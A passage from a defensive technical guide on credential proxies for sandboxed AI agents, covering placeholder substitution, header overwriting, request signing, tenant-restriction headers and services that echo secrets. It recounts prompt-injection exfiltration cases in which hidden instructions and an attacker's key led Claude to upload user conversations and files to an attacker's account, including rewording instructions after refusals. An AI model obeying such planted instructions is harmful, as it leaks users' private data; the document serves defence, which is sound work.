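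**Bodies.** In the OAuth example, the narrow rule protects the client secret, but the agent receives an access token in the endpoint's response. That token is new to the proxy, which can't recognize it in later requests. It is better for the proxy to make the exchange itself. Permit.io's *Credentials & Connections* describes a setup in which the operator authorizes the connection once in a browser, and the proxy then refreshes the access token and adds it to the agent's requests.

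Replacing text in a body takes more work than in a header because the proxy has to hold the whole body in memory and correct its length afterward. OpenShell's developers put this off because their proxy streams bodies. Infisical's *Proxied Services* scans only uncompressed bodies of up to 10 MiB and forwards the rest unchanged. Forwarding a body unchanged can make a legitimate request fail, but it can't leak the secret.

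**WebSocket messages.** A WebSocket is a connection that starts as an HTTP request and then carries messages in both directions. Some services check a credential in the opening request, where a header rule can work. Home Assistant, a program for controlling household devices, requires it in the first message instead. The client scrambles each message with a short key sent alongside it and may split the message into several frames, so the proxy has to unscramble and reassemble the message before it can find the placeholder. Infisical and Novita AI don't substitute secrets in WebSocket messages. An operator who needs to keep the secret out of the sandbox could run a small program outside it that signs in and relays the agent's messages.

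Products also differ in what they allow by default. According to *Sandboxes that lie about their secrets*, a post about microsandbox, the product allows secrets in headers and Basic authentication by default, but in queries and bodies only if the operator enables them. BoxLite replaces placeholders in headers, queries and bodies but not in paths, so it doesn't work with Telegram, which expects the token in the path, and it doesn't prevent a secret from being posted in a public issue. An operator moving a rule between products should therefore set the locations explicitly.

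### Decoding Basic authentication

HTTP Basic authentication joins a user name and password with a colon and encodes the result in base64, which represents arbitrary bytes with 64 common characters. If the user name is `user` and the password is the placeholder, the client sends:

```
Authorization: Basic dXNlcjpQTEFDRUhPTERFUg==
```

The string `PLACEHOLDER` doesn't appear in this header, so a literal search finds nothing, and GitHub receives the wrong password. Searching for the placeholder's own base64 form isn't reliable either. Base64 encodes three bytes at a time, so the result depends on how many bytes come before the placeholder. With the user name `me`, the header is:

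```
Authorization: Basic bWU6UExBQ0VIT0xERVI=
```

The proxy therefore has to decode the value, split it at the first colon, replace the placeholder in the password, and re-encode the result. OpenShell now does this. For APIs that take a key as the user name and leave the password empty, the rule should specify the user name instead.

dvergr's *Boundary secret injection*, the design notes for another agent sandbox, avoids decoding. The host encodes the real user name and password in advance, and the placeholder stands for the whole encoded string. The agent's code sends `Basic` followed by the placeholder, which a literal search can find. This works for code written with the proxy in mind, but ordinary clients such as Git encode whatever password they receive.

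### Substitution, overwriting and signing

With overwriting, the operator decides where the secret goes. The agent has no string that the proxy would replace with the token, so it can't put the token in an issue. With signing, the proxy uses the secret to compute a signature for the request and sends the signature instead of the secret.

| | Substitution | Overwriting | Signing |
|---|---|---|---|
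| What the agent sends | the placeholder | no credential, or a fake one | a request with no valid signature |
| Who decides where the secret goes | the agent, within the rule | the operator | nobody, because it stays in the proxy |
| What the upstream receives | the secret | the secret | a signature for one request |
| Main drawback | the agent can put the placeholder in the wrong place | every matching request carries the secret, even if the agent didn't ask for it | few services support it |

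For a service with one credential in one header, overwriting is usually the better choice. Infisical recommends substitution for clients that refuse to start without a realistic key, but many of them will start with a fake key in the environment, which the proxy can overwrite in outgoing requests. If the agent publishes the fake key, no secret leaks. Substitution is more useful when an agent has to choose between two tokens for the same host, or when some requests should go out without a credential.

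Overwriting has to replace every existing copy of the header, because the upstream service could otherwise use any copy that remains. The sample code in Cloudflare (2026) does this with `headers.set`, and Vercel describes a firewall that "adds or replaces" the header. Bashkit lets a request continue if it can't add the credential. This doesn't expose the real secret, but a header supplied by the agent could then reach the service, perhaps with an attacker's credential. It would be safer to refuse the request.

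The two methods can also run together. Alibaba Cloud's *Outbound request header transformation* specifies that the platform replaces placeholders first and then sets the configured headers, so the configured value overrides any substituted value in the same header. A loose substitution rule is still a risk when the platform overwrites the Authorization header, because the agent could put the placeholder in another header.

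### How AWS request signing works

Amazon Web Services (AWS) gives each client an access key ID, which isn't secret, and a secret key. Under its Signature Version 4 scheme, a proxy signs a request as follows.

1. It writes the method, path, query, selected headers and a hash of the body in a standard form, and hashes the result.
2. It combines that hash with the time, the AWS region and the service's name. This is the string to sign.
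3. It derives a signing key from the secret key, and uses that to calculate the signature:

k₁ = HMAC("AWS4" + secret key, date)

k₂ = HMAC(k₁, region)

k₃ = HMAC(k₂, service)

k₄ = HMAC(k₃, "aws4_request")

signature = HMAC(k₄, string to sign)

4. It puts the access key ID and the signature in the Authorization header. AWS repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key and compares the results.

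Substitution doesn't work for requests signed with a secret key. The agent's client has only a placeholder, so it calculates the signature from that, and neither the placeholder nor the key appears in the request. The proxy has to discard that signature and calculate a new one with the real key. The placeholder design in OpenShell's issue excludes AWS signing for this reason.

A service that never receives the secret key can't publish or return it. If the agent obtains a signature, it can at most repeat the same request for a few minutes, because changing the body or any signed header invalidates the signature.

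Permit.io's proxy doesn't store a permanent AWS key either. It requests temporary credentials, which last between 15 minutes and 12 hours, and signs requests only for the one region and service that the operator configured. These requests also include a session token, which leaves the proxy but is useless without the matching secret key.

Like binding, signing protects the key without limiting what a manipulated agent does with it. It also breaks some ordinary tasks. For example, AWS client libraries can create a signed download link without contacting AWS. That calculation doesn't pass through the proxy, so the library signs the link with the placeholder, and AWS rejects it.

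GitHub's API expects a bearer token, so the proxy can't sign each request. The closest alternative is a short-lived token. Infisical can create a GitHub App token for each agent session and replace it before it expires. If a rule allows the token in too many parts of a request, the agent could still publish it, but an attacker would have less time to use it.

### Stricter checks before substitution

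If a proxy does use substitution, it should compare the whole field with the expected value. For the GitHub token, the Authorization header must be exactly `Bearer PLACEHOLDER`. A search for the placeholder anywhere in the header would also accept `Note PLACEHOLDER`, and a service that doesn't recognize `Note` might repeat the entire value, including the real token, in an error message. Substring searches can also confuse two secrets. If the placeholders are `KEY` and `KEY_ADMIN`, replacing `KEY` first turns `KEY_ADMIN` into the first secret followed by `_ADMIN`.

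When only part of a field can be fixed in advance, the placeholder should at least be hard to produce by accident. Agent Vault, Infisical's open-source credential proxy, rejects `account_sid` as a placeholder because it could be an ordinary path segment, but accepts `__account_sid__`. It also limits placeholders to characters that never need encoding in a URL, so a client library is unlikely to alter them.

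The proxy should replace the placeholder once and refuse a request that contains it twice in the permitted field. Infisical instead replaces every occurrence in the locations that the operator selects. The proxy also shouldn't search the text it has just inserted for placeholders. According to Blaxel's *Proxy secrets injection*, if a secret contains the placeholder syntax, Blaxel inserts it unchanged and doesn't interpret it again.

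A placeholder in any other part of the request is a reason to refuse the whole request. dvergr does this, and blocks placeholders in bodies by default. The public issue would then never appear, and the operator would get a log entry pointing to the manipulation. The agent can avoid this check by splitting or encoding the placeholder, but then the proxy has nothing to replace and the token stays safe. Refusal causes some false alarms, such as when an agent commits a configuration file that contains the placeholder. An operator who can't accept those can have the proxy forward the placeholder unchanged, which also protects the token.

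The proxy should refuse to load a header secret that contains a line break or a null byte, so that the operator finds the mistake before the agent starts. People often save a secret to a file that ends with a line break, and in an HTTP/1.1 header a line break ends the header and starts the next. For a form field, the proxy should encode the secret instead, because an unencoded `&` would start a new field.

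### Infisical's surfaces

Infisical uses the term "surfaces" for the parts of a request where its proxy can look for placeholders. Each substitution rule lists one or more of `header`, `path`, `query` and `body`, and Infisical's API rejects an empty list. The proxy ignores placeholders everywhere else. The manual describes this scoping as "the security boundary". Infisical's GitHub template selects only `header`, so the proxy doesn't insert the secret into the text of a public issue. A rule for Telegram would select only `path`.

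However, a surface covers more than one field. Agent Vault's documentation warns that its `header` surface includes every outgoing header. Similarly, a `body` rule that allows a client secret in a form allows it in every field of that form. Limiting the rule to a path where the service doesn't publish anything, such as an OAuth token endpoint, reduces this risk. Infisical's hosted Agent Vault lets an operator restrict a service to certain methods and path prefixes. The open-source documentation reserves `body` for a future version. By default, a rule covers the path and query, and the operator has to select headers explicitly.

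### CapSeal's request schemas

Jin and colleagues' CapSeal system gives the agent less freedom than a proxy does. The agent asks for permission to make one kind of request, and a trusted program called the broker sends the request. In the paper's example, the permission covers a POST to `/v1/chat/completions` at api.example.com, with a body that matches a particular schema.

The broker checks the method, host and path, limits the size of the body, and accepts only listed headers. It rejects authentication headers from the agent and adds the real credential itself. It also checks the body against the schema, which is written in JSON Type Definition, a language for specifying the fields a JSON document may have and their types.

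A schema can stop actions that a method and path rule can't. For example, a PATCH to the same path can edit a private repository's description or make the repository public. A schema that allows only the `description` field would permit the first change and refuse the second. But a schema can't detect private information in a text field, so an issue that quotes private source code would match a schema for issues. CapSeal keeps the token out of the issue without relying on the schema, because the agent has no placeholder that the broker would replace with the token.

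The paper reports results, although its abstract mentions only an evaluation plan. Jin and colleagues used scripted requests over HTTP and SSH, a protocol for running commands on another machine, to compare CapSeal with two systems that give the secret directly to the agent.

| Test | Two direct systems | CapSeal |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP key revealed | 100% | 0% |
| SSH key revealed | 0% | 0% |
| Credential used outside its permitted scope | 0% | 0% |
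| Legitimate request completed | 100% | 100% |

The HTTP result follows from the design, since an agent can't reveal a key it doesn't have. The scope test doesn't show that CapSeal's restrictions made a difference, because all three systems blocked every forbidden use. The reported confidence interval for a rate of zero runs up to 3.7 percent, which corresponds to about 100 trials. None of the scenarios tested the schema by sending a forbidden body with a permitted method and path.

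CapSeal added a median of 0.149 milliseconds to an HTTP request to a server on the same machine, which is tiny compared with the time a request to GitHub takes. But someone has to write a schema for each kind of request, which is a lot of work for an agent that uses hundreds of endpoints.

ZenML's tutorial takes a similar approach with ordinary functions. The agent supplies the arguments, and a function outside the sandbox fetches the secret and makes the call. For the GitHub agent, an operator could provide a function that takes a title and some text and opens an issue in one repository. The agent then cannot control the headers or the path, and the function can send the text to a person for approval before opening the issue.

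## Permitted hosts where an attacker can hold an account

api.github.com is a multi-tenant host, a single host name that serves many unrelated customers. Everyone with a GitHub account sends API requests to it, and an attacker can open an account too. A request can therefore reach the right server, with the token in the right header, and still put the operator's source code in a stranger's repository. Under a wildcard rule, an attacker may run one of the matching servers, but on a multi-tenant host the attacker can receive data with only an account.

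Services differ in how they identify the customer a request concerns. GitHub mostly uses the path, which names the owner and the repository. A model provider usually uses the key, so two customers can send requests to the same URL that are identical except for the key, and the results will be in different accounts. Other services use the host name or a field in the body. The control has to fit both the service and the harm it is meant to prevent.

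| Harm | Example | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| The secret ends up where the attacker can read it | the agent puts its placeholder in the text of a public issue | substitution in the authentication header only |
| The agent's data goes to the attacker's account under the attacker's key | the agent uploads a private file with a key it found in a malicious document | overwriting, or refusing every other credential |
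| The operator's key acts on a resource the attacker controls | the agent posts private code as a comment in the attacker's repository | a rule or a credential limited to the operator's own resources |

A binding rule doesn't stop an upload made with the attacker's own key, because the request contains none of the operator's secrets. A rule that permits all of GitHub also doesn't stop a comment that uses the operator's token to post code to the attacker's repository. GitHub doesn't show the token to the repository's owner, but the attacker can read the code in the comment.

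### Files sent to an attacker's account

Researchers have demonstrated uploads under an attacker's key in Anthropic's own products. Anthropic's model Claude can run code in a sandbox on claude.ai, and in 2025 that code could by default reach a short list of hosts. The list was mainly for installing software packages, but it also included api.anthropic.com. In October 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* that this access was enough to steal data. He gave Claude a document that contained hidden instructions and an attacker's API key. Claude saved the user's last conversation to a file and used the key to upload it through Anthropic's Files API, which put the file in the attacker's account.

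The attack worked the first time Rehberger tried it. Claude refused his later attempts until he changed the instructions. Rehberger suggested that the sandbox let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

Anthropic closed his report within an hour as a model safety issue outside the scope of its disclosure programme. On 30 October it reversed that decision, confirmed that such vulnerabilities are in scope, and blamed a process error.

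In January 2026 Anthropic released a preview of Claude Cowork, an agent that works on files in a folder the user selects. Two days later the security company PromptArmor reported the same fault in Cowork in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. In PromptArmor's test, Claude uploaded a loan estimate with partial Social Security numbers without needing the user's approval. The main demonstration used Claude Haiku, a smaller model, but the more resistant Opus 4.5 also uploaded customer records in a separate test.

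Apostol (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* that Anthropic was updating Cowork's virtual machine in response. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, describes the fix. A proxy inside the virtual machine intercepts requests to Anthropic's API and passes only those that carry the session token issued to that machine. It also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something on the agent's behalf. Anthropic concluded that an allowlist entry is better understood as granting access to every function the host offers, since allowing api.anthropic.com had meant allowing uploads to any Anthropic account.

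That fix is for Cowork, and the status of claude.ai is less clear. *Three Vulnerabilities, One Click* (Luz, 2026) found the same route in claude.ai in March 2026, when Anthropic was still working on the problem. Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude* warns that someone can trick Claude into sending data to third parties. It recommends that cautious organizations start with network access off, although connections to MCP tools still work in that setting. Anthropic's *Using Cowork safely* describes tasks that run on Anthropic's servers instead of the user's machine, so Cowork may also have changed since May.

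### Why overwriting blocks this route

A proxy that always overwrites the authentication header doesn't have to recognize the attacker's key. If the agent sends a request with that key, the proxy replaces the key with the operator's, so the provider stores the file in the operator's account, where the attacker can't read it. Docker's *Credentials* describes this overwriting for the built-in services of Docker Sandboxes. The same manual describes experimental custom secrets, which the proxy substitutes wherever their placeholder appears. Substitution alone doesn't prevent an upload to the attacker's account, because a request with the attacker's key contains no placeholder to replace.

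A proxy that uses substitution can get the same protection by refusing any request to the host when the request's authentication field holds something other than the expected placeholder. Refusal also produces an error and a log entry. If the proxy overwrites the field instead, the upload succeeds, and the manipulation of the agent may go unnoticed.

Both methods have to cover every place where the service accepts a credential. Anthropic's API takes an API key in `x-api-key` and an OAuth token in `Authorization`, so a proxy that controls only one of these headers may let an attacker's credential through in the other. Storage services accept a signature in the query string, so an attacker can prepare a signed link for uploads to their own bucket. The proxy should remove or refuse every credential it didn't add, on every path. If it overwrites the key only on model requests and forwards everything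 else unchanged, a file upload still goes out under the attacker's key.

Anthropic put its proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers can't tell a Cowork request from any other customer's. A proxy on the host computer could make the same check and would be harder to disable from a compromised virtual machine.

Overwriting the key in a request works for Anthropic because the key determines which account the request uses. On GitHub, the path determines the repository, so an overwriting proxy would attach the operator's token to a request that posts a comment in the attacker's repository, helping the request succeed.

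### Naming the operator's own resource

The strongest control is a rule that allows only URLs for the operator's own resource. It works whichever key the request carries, because the proxy blocks requests for any other resource before it checks the credential. For the GitHub token, a rule that allows only `/repos/example/**` excludes the attacker's repositories. In ZenML's tutorial, by contrast, any call to an allowed host gets the credential, whatever its path. Some services can give a customer its own host name. GitHub's *Enterprise access restrictions now supports multiple enterprises* (2025) recommends an edition that puts each company on its own subdomain of GHE.com, so the host name identifies the customer.

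The named resource also has to be private. If `example/app` is a public repository, an agent can publish private code there in a permitted issue.

Object storage is a good test of such a rule, because the customer's name can appear in two places. A storage service keeps files in buckets, each of which belongs to one customer. Suppose the agent saves build logs in the operator's bucket, `example-builds`, and the attacker owns a bucket called `attacker-files`. Amazon's S3, and many services that copy its interface, accept the bucket in the host or in the path:

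```
https://example-builds.s3.example.com/logs/today.txt
https://s3.example.com/example-builds/logs/today.txt
```

Both URLs refer to the same file, but they need different rules.

| Host in the rule | Path in the rule | Can the agent reach `attacker-files`? |
|---|---|---|
| `example-builds.s3.example.com` | `/**` | no |
| `s3.example.com` | `/example-builds/**` | no |
| `s3.example.com` | `/**` | yes, with the bucket in the path |
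| `*.s3.example.com` | `/example-builds/**` | yes, with the bucket in the host |

The rule with the wildcard can allow requests to an attacker's bucket even though it names the operator's. When the host names the bucket, the path is only a file name, and the attacker's bucket can contain a file called `example-builds/logs/today.txt`. The operator should choose one form, configure the agent's client to use it, and refuse the other. Putting the bucket in the host is safer because the proxy can compare an exact host and doesn't depend on how the storage service interprets a path.

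The `x-amz-copy-source` header makes S3 copy a file from another bucket. If the key can read the payroll bucket, an agent could use this header to copy a payroll file into `example-builds` and then read the copy. The proxy should refuse the header unless it names a permitted bucket. The proxy can also set `x-amz-expected-bucket-owner` to the expected owner's account number before signing a request, so that S3 rejects the request if the bucket belongs to a different account. This protects an operator who deletes a bucket but forgets to remove the rule that permits it, because someone else might then create a bucket with the same name.

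### Limiting the credential

The next strongest control is a credential that works only on the operator's resource. The service enforces this limit itself, so it still holds if the proxy misreads a path. In the storage example, the operator creates a key that can only read and write files in `example-builds`. In AWS, access to a bucket in another account needs permission from both accounts. The attacker can set `attacker-files` to accept uploads from the operator's key, but the uploads still fail because the key has no permission to write there.

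GitHub has two kinds of personal access token. A classic token with access to public repositories can open an issue in any of them, including the attacker's, but a fine-grained token limited to `example/app` can't write to strangers' repositories.

This control ranks below a URL rule because it restricts only the operator's credential. An attacker's key has whatever permissions the attacker gave it, so the operator still needs to overwrite that key.

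### Tenant-restriction headers

Some services let a company's proxy specify which customer accounts its network may use. The proxy adds a header listing the permitted accounts' identifiers, and the service refuses credentials from any other account. Companies introduced these headers to stop employees from signing in with personal accounts, but the headers can also stop an agent from using an attacker's key. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to add the header, which a credential proxy already does.

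The header names below come from Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions*, GitHub's documentation, Microsoft's *Plan a tenant restrictions v1 migration to tenant restrictions v2* and, for Google, a manual from the security company Trend Micro.

| Service | Header | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | `anthropic-allowed-org-ids` | up to 500 organization IDs |
| GitHub | `sec-GitHub-allowed-enterprise` | up to 20 enterprise IDs |
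| Microsoft Entra ID | `sec-Restrict-Tenant-Access-Policy` | a tenant ID and a policy ID |
| Google Workspace | `X-GoogApps-Allowed-Domains` | the company's registered domains |

Anthropic's tenant restrictions cover API keys and OAuth tokens as well as ordinary sign-ins, so they should block the kind of upload that Rehberger and PromptArmor demonstrated. Requests for an organization that isn't listed in the header get a 403 error. Anthropic tells administrators to overwrite the header on every request, even when it is already present, because a manipulated agent could otherwise supply the header itself and name the attacker's organization. Anthropic's service for US government agencies uses a different header, `Anthropic-Allowed-Tenant-Ids`, according to Anthropic's *Tenant restrictions*.

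**GitHub.** The header works only for enterprises with managed users, whose accounts the company creates and controls, and an owner has to turn it on. It blocks personal access tokens from outside accounts. It also blocks GitHub App tokens from writing outside the enterprise, which is enough to stop an upload, but still lets them read. It has no effect on Git over SSH, so the operator has to block port 22 on github.com and the host ssh.github.com separately. GitHub raised the limit from one enterprise to 20 in October 2025, but the troubleshooting table in its documentation still lists an error for naming more than one, so an operator with several enterprises should test the header first.

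**Microsoft.** Microsoft's *Set up tenant restrictions v2* explains that the restriction protects only sign-in when a company's own proxy adds the header. This is a serious gap for agents, because an attacker can sign in elsewhere and give the agent the resulting token. Bley (2024), a product manager at Microsoft, writes that the company's "universal" version, which runs through Microsoft's own network service, prevents this. The setup guide claims only sign-in protection for the universal version, so an operator should test it with a token from an outside account before relying on it.

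Trend Micro's manual also lists a header for Dropbox. *Configure Custom Headers* (2026), a page that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, lists one for ChatGPT.

A tenant-restriction header normally restricts only which accounts' credentials can be used, so it blocks the attacker's key but still allows the operator's key to act on the attacker's resources. GitHub's managed users are an exception in practice, because GitHub doesn't let them open issues or push code outside their enterprise.

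### Policies for a whole organization

Cloud providers can also restrict access to resources by the organization that owns them. An AWS customer can use the `aws:ResourceOrgID` condition in a policy that denies its own credentials access to anything outside the company. The operator's key then can't write to `attacker-files`, even if a proxy rule is too broad. This is the loosest of the controls, because the agent can still use any of the company's buckets that its key can reach. Operators also tend to need exceptions, since some AWS tools download files from buckets that Amazon owns. These exceptions should allow only reads.

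The policy doesn't apply to the attacker's key, which belongs to a different organization. To restrict that key, a company can send its S3 traffic through a private connection, called a VPC endpoint, and attach a policy that checks the owners of both the key and the bucket. On Google Cloud, the proxy can list the permitted organizations in the `X-Goog-Allowed-Resources` header, and Google refuses requests for resources that belong to any other organization.

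### When only the body names the account

In the JSON interface of Amazon's message queue service, SQS, a client sends each message as a POST to `/`, with the account number and the queue's name in a body field called `QueueUrl`. A message to the operator's queue and a message to the attacker's queue therefore have the same host, method and path. Overwriting the credential doesn't block messages to the attacker's queue, because the attacker can set it to accept messages from anyone.

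The proxy can still check the destination if it parses the body and compares `QueueUrl` with the permitted value. It should refuse any body that it can't decode or in which the field appears twice, since two JSON parsers may choose different copies. It then has to rebuild the body from the parsed values and sign that version. A request schema like CapSeal's could do the comparison by listing one permitted value for the field.

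A request's body can also expose the operator's data, even when the URL names the operator's own bucket. For example, the body of a PUT request to `/example-builds?policy` can give the attacker's account permission to read everything in that bucket. The agent's key shouldn't have permission to change a bucket's settings, and the rule should block requests with the query parameters used to do so.

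If the proxy can't check the body, the operator has to rely on a limited credential or an organization policy. Some services offer neither, so an agent allowed to use such a host can send data to any of its customers. Overwriting the key helps only if the key alone determines the account. The operator can replace direct access with a function outside the sandbox that fills in the account identifier. Otherwise, an agent that can reach the host shouldn't have access to private files.

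## How services send a credential back to the caller

Even when a request reaches the right account on the right server, the server may repeat the secret in its response. Once an agent has read the GitHub token in a response, the binding rule no longer protects it. Varlock's manual says that real APIs rarely return credentials, but it gives no figures. It advises operators to bind secrets only to hosts they trust not to return them.

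An echo is a response that contains a credential sent in a request. The echo is immediate if it answers the same request that carried the credential, and stored if it comes later, when someone retrieves a copy that the service saved.

### Debugging endpoints

Many APIs have an endpoint that repeats the caller's request so that a programmer can check it. Slack's *api.test method* describes one on the same host as the rest of Slack's API. If a client sends `foo=bar`, the response contains `"args": {"foo": "bar"}`.

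The documented response contains arguments but no headers, so a token in the Authorization header wouldn't appear in it. But Slack's `auth.test` method also accepts the token as a POST parameter, and Slack's command-line tool puts it in the body of form-encoded calls. A proxy that supports those calls has to replace the placeholder with the secret in the body. If it does this throughout the body instead of only in the `token` field, a manipulated agent could put the placeholder in another field and read the real token in the response.

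Documented echo responses differ in whether they include the caller's credential. The documentation for a Flickr client on pkg.go.dev shows that Flickr's echo method returns the API key in its own field. The Cooper Hewitt museum's echo method requires an access token, but the sample response omits it. An operator would have to call the method to find out whether real responses also omit the token.

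Other debugging endpoints return headers, like the public echo services that Kenney and colleagues used in their test. Developers sometimes add such an endpoint to an internal service while debugging and forget to remove it.

### The TRACE method

HTTP's TRACE method, used for debugging, asks the server to return the request as it arrived, so the client can see any changes that machines along the way made. mda2av's *METHOD-TRACE*, a page from a set of server tests, quotes the rule in RFC 9110 that a client must not put sensitive data in a TRACE request.

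An agent's client can leave secrets out of its TRACE requests and still receive one in the response. The client sends only a placeholder, the credential proxy replaces it with the real token, and the server returns the altered request. GitLab's *TRACE HTTP method enabled* warns that a TRACE response may include sensitive data added by intermediary proxies.

CERT Coordination Center's *Web servers enable HTTP TRACE method by default* (January 2003) warned that attackers could use TRACE responses to get cookies and authentication data. The next month, Eissing (2003) suggested on an IETF mailing list that servers omit the Authorization, Cookie and Proxy-Authorization headers from these responses. RFC 9110 now recommends, but doesn't require, excluding fields that are likely to be sensitive. A server may also not treat a service's own header, such as `x-api-key`, as sensitive.

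Many servers refuse TRACE, usually with status 405, but the Apache web server enables it by default. GitLab advises Apache administrators to remove the `TraceEnable` setting or set it to `off`, but removing the setting leaves TRACE enabled.

A server in front of the application may answer a TRACE request instead. MDN's *TRACE request method* explains that a client can set a `Max-Forwards` header, and the first server to receive a value of 0 returns the request. That server could be a load balancer with different settings from the application behind it. It could also be the credential proxy, which would return the secret to the caller if it answered after substitution.

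The proxy should therefore refuse TRACE before it substitutes anything. A rule that permits only GET, POST and PATCH already does this, as long as the proxy also removes method-override headers.

### Error messages and debug pages

Some services quote a rejected key in the error message. OpenAI's *Incorrect API key provided* shows a message containing the key with most characters replaced by asterisks. The visible characters help users identify which key their program sent.

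LiteLLM, a gateway that connects programs to many model providers, has included a rejected key in full in an error message. In the support thread *Rider cannot connect to LiteLLM AI provider*, a user described testing the connection from Rider, a code editor. The LiteLLM server's log recorded "Received=raspberry, expected to start with 'sk-'". The user suspected that Rider's developers had left `raspberry` in the program as a test key.

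A rejected key may still work elsewhere. If an operator accidentally sets the proxy to send a GitHub token to LiteLLM, LiteLLM rejects the token because it has the wrong prefix, and an error message like that one would contain a working GitHub credential. A service can also reject its own valid key because the proxy put it in the wrong place, as FRED did in the test by Kenney and colleagues.

Programs can also reveal a secret accidentally. LiteLLM's *fix(main.py): fix key leak error when unknown provider given* removed code that put all of a function's arguments, which could include a key, into an exception message. The developers also added an automated test to keep this pattern out of the code.

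When an application crashes, web frameworks often produce a report that can include the request's headers, the program's variables and a stack trace, which lists the functions that were running. Django, a Python framework, hides values whose names contain words on a list, such as `TOKEN`, `KEY` or `SECRET`. Django's name for the Authorization header, `HTTP_AUTHORIZATION`, did not match any word on the list. Bidart (2024) reported the problem in *SafeExceptionReporterFilter should filter settings and headers such as HTTP_AUTHORIZATION*, and the developers fixed it by adding `AUTH`. Bidart notes that Django documents this filtering as a "best effort solution".

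A variable with a harmless name can still hold a secret. *Database password visible on debug page in local variable* (bytej4ck, 2024) reports that Django's debug page displayed a database password. In the discussion, another developer suggested a similar filter for local variables but worried about its effect on performance.

### Echoes that arrive later

The Django fault could also cause a stored echo. Django can email crash reports to administrators, and according to the report that prompted the fix, those emails would contain the token. An agent with access to an administrator's mailbox could find the token there hours later, in a response from the mail service.

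Spring Boot, a Java framework, can keep a similar record on purpose. Its in-memory store keeps the last 100 requests and responses by default, and Spring recommends it only for development, according to Spring's *Recording HTTP Exchanges*. A GET request to `/actuator/httpexchanges` returns the record, including request headers, according to Spring's *HTTP Exchanges (httpexchanges)*.

The code reproduced in Tessl's *endpoint properties* leaves out the Authorization and Cookie headers unless a developer chooses to include them. But it would treat `x-api-key` as an ordinary header and keep any key it contains in the record. If one agent calls an internal service with a key in that header, a second agent with no permission to use the key could read it from the record an hour later. A proxy that searches a response only for secrets it added to the matching request would miss the key. Spring can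 also serve the record on a separate port, where the proxy may have no binding rule.

A service can return a secret long after receiving it if the secret is saved in account settings. For example, if an agent saves a database password in a service's settings through the proxy, and the service displays its settings in full, a later GET request reveals the password. *Credentials & Connections* specifies that no interface to the Permit.io proxy's own credential store returns a stored secret, even to an administrator.

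GitHub's webhooks produced a more unusual stored echo. A webhook sends a message to a chosen URL when something happens in a repository. The repository's owner can give GitHub a secret for signing these messages, so the receiver can check where they came from. HashiCorp's *HCSEC-2026-09* (2026) reports that a bug put the base64-encoded secret into a header called `X-Github-Encoded-Secret`. The bug affected some messages from 11 September to 10 December 2025, and again briefly on 5 January 2026. GitHub fixed it on 26 January and began notifying owners in April.

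The secret went only to the receiving server, which normally has a copy already. CircleCI's *GitHub Webhook Secret Exposure* (2026) reports that GitHub had no evidence of interception. The main danger was that machines in between may have logged the secret, and HashiCorp advised customers to search their load balancers, gateways and logging systems for the header. An agent reading those logs to diagnose a failed build could have found the secret months later. GitHub delivered the messages directly, so the operator's credential proxy could not inspect them.

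### Newly issued credentials

Some endpoints return credentials that are new to the proxy, so it can't find them by searching the response for secrets it already holds. OAuth token endpoints do this every time a client renews its access. An access token often expires within hours, and the client uses a longer-lived refresh token to get another. The proxy has to take part in this exchange to keep both tokens from the agent.

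1. The agent's client sends a POST to the token endpoint with a placeholder for the refresh token.
2. The proxy recognizes the endpoint by its host and path, and substitutes the real refresh token.
3. The service returns a new access token and sometimes a new refresh token.
4. The proxy saves the real tokens and puts placeholders in their place before it passes the response to the agent.
5. The agent sends the access token's placeholder to an API, and the proxy substitutes the real token if a binding rule permits that destination.

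Some services cancel the old refresh token as soon as they issue a new one, so the proxy must save the new token before replying. If it replied first and crashed before saving, the operator would be left without a working token.

Docker Sandboxes supports this arrangement. In Docker's *Kits v2*, each kit specifies the token endpoint, the placeholders and the `resourceHosts`, the API hosts that may receive the access token. The access and refresh tokens need separate binding rules, because only the token endpoint should receive the refresh token. The operator should set both rules in advance and never take a permitted host from the response.

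The kit's author can turn this protection off with `passthrough: true`. The proxy then sends the token response into the sandbox unchanged, which Docker acknowledges "reduces credential isolation". The agent can read both real tokens and send them to attacker.example. If the refresh token works without a client secret, the attacker can renew access from another machine until someone revokes the token. Some clients may need the real token, for example to read account details encoded in it, but an operator should assume that a kit with this option gives the agent the credential.

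A proxy can make the same mistake by accident if it doesn't recognize the endpoint or the field containing the token. The v2 format lets a kit specify different field names, but Docker's guidance for newer kits requires the refresh token to be in `refresh_token`. When a proxy recognizes the endpoint, writing a new response with only the placeholders, expiry time and permissions is safer than editing the original. If the proxy can't parse the original, it should withhold it.

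Key-creation endpoints are a bigger problem, because the new key may have wider permissions than the agent's task needs. OpenAI's API reference lists `POST /organization/admin_api_keys`, which creates an administrator key. On GitHub, a POST to `/repos/example/app/actions/runners/registration-token` returns a token for attaching a new build machine. The sample rule in fnox's manual permits that request, so only the permissions of the injected GitHub token can stop it.

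An agent can also gain access without receiving a secret in the response, and scrubbing can't prevent this. For example, GitHub lets a repository administrator register a deploy key, which is the public half of an SSH key pair. A manipulated agent could generate the pair itself, register the public half through the proxy and keep the private half.

Session cookies are easier to overlook. Some services respond to a valid key with a `Set-Cookie` header, and the cookie then works in place of the key. The proxy should remove the cookie, or store it and give the agent a placeholder.

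### Encoded and shortened copies

A response may contain the secret in a different form. That form matters only if someone can authenticate with it or recover the secret from it.

| Form | Can an attacker use it? |
|---|---|
| Basic authentication string | yes, either unchanged or after decoding it |
| base64, percent-encoded or escaped copy | yes, after decoding it |
| shortened key | no, if enough random characters remain hidden |
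| hash | usually not, if the secret is long and random |
| signature | only for the message it covers, if the secret is long and random |

Infisical notes that many APIs take their key as the Basic authentication user name. Decoding the authentication string for such an API reveals the whole key. In dvergr, the placeholder stands for the encoded user name and password together. If a service decodes the string and returns only the password, the returned value doesn't match the one dvergr stored.

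The risk from a shortened key depends on how much stays hidden. If 26 random letters and digits are missing, there are 62²⁶ possibilities, or about 4 × 10⁴⁶. If a service hides only four characters of an eight-character password, there are about 15 million possibilities, which a computer can try quickly if nothing limits its attempts. Two error messages that hide different parts of the same key can together reveal all of it.

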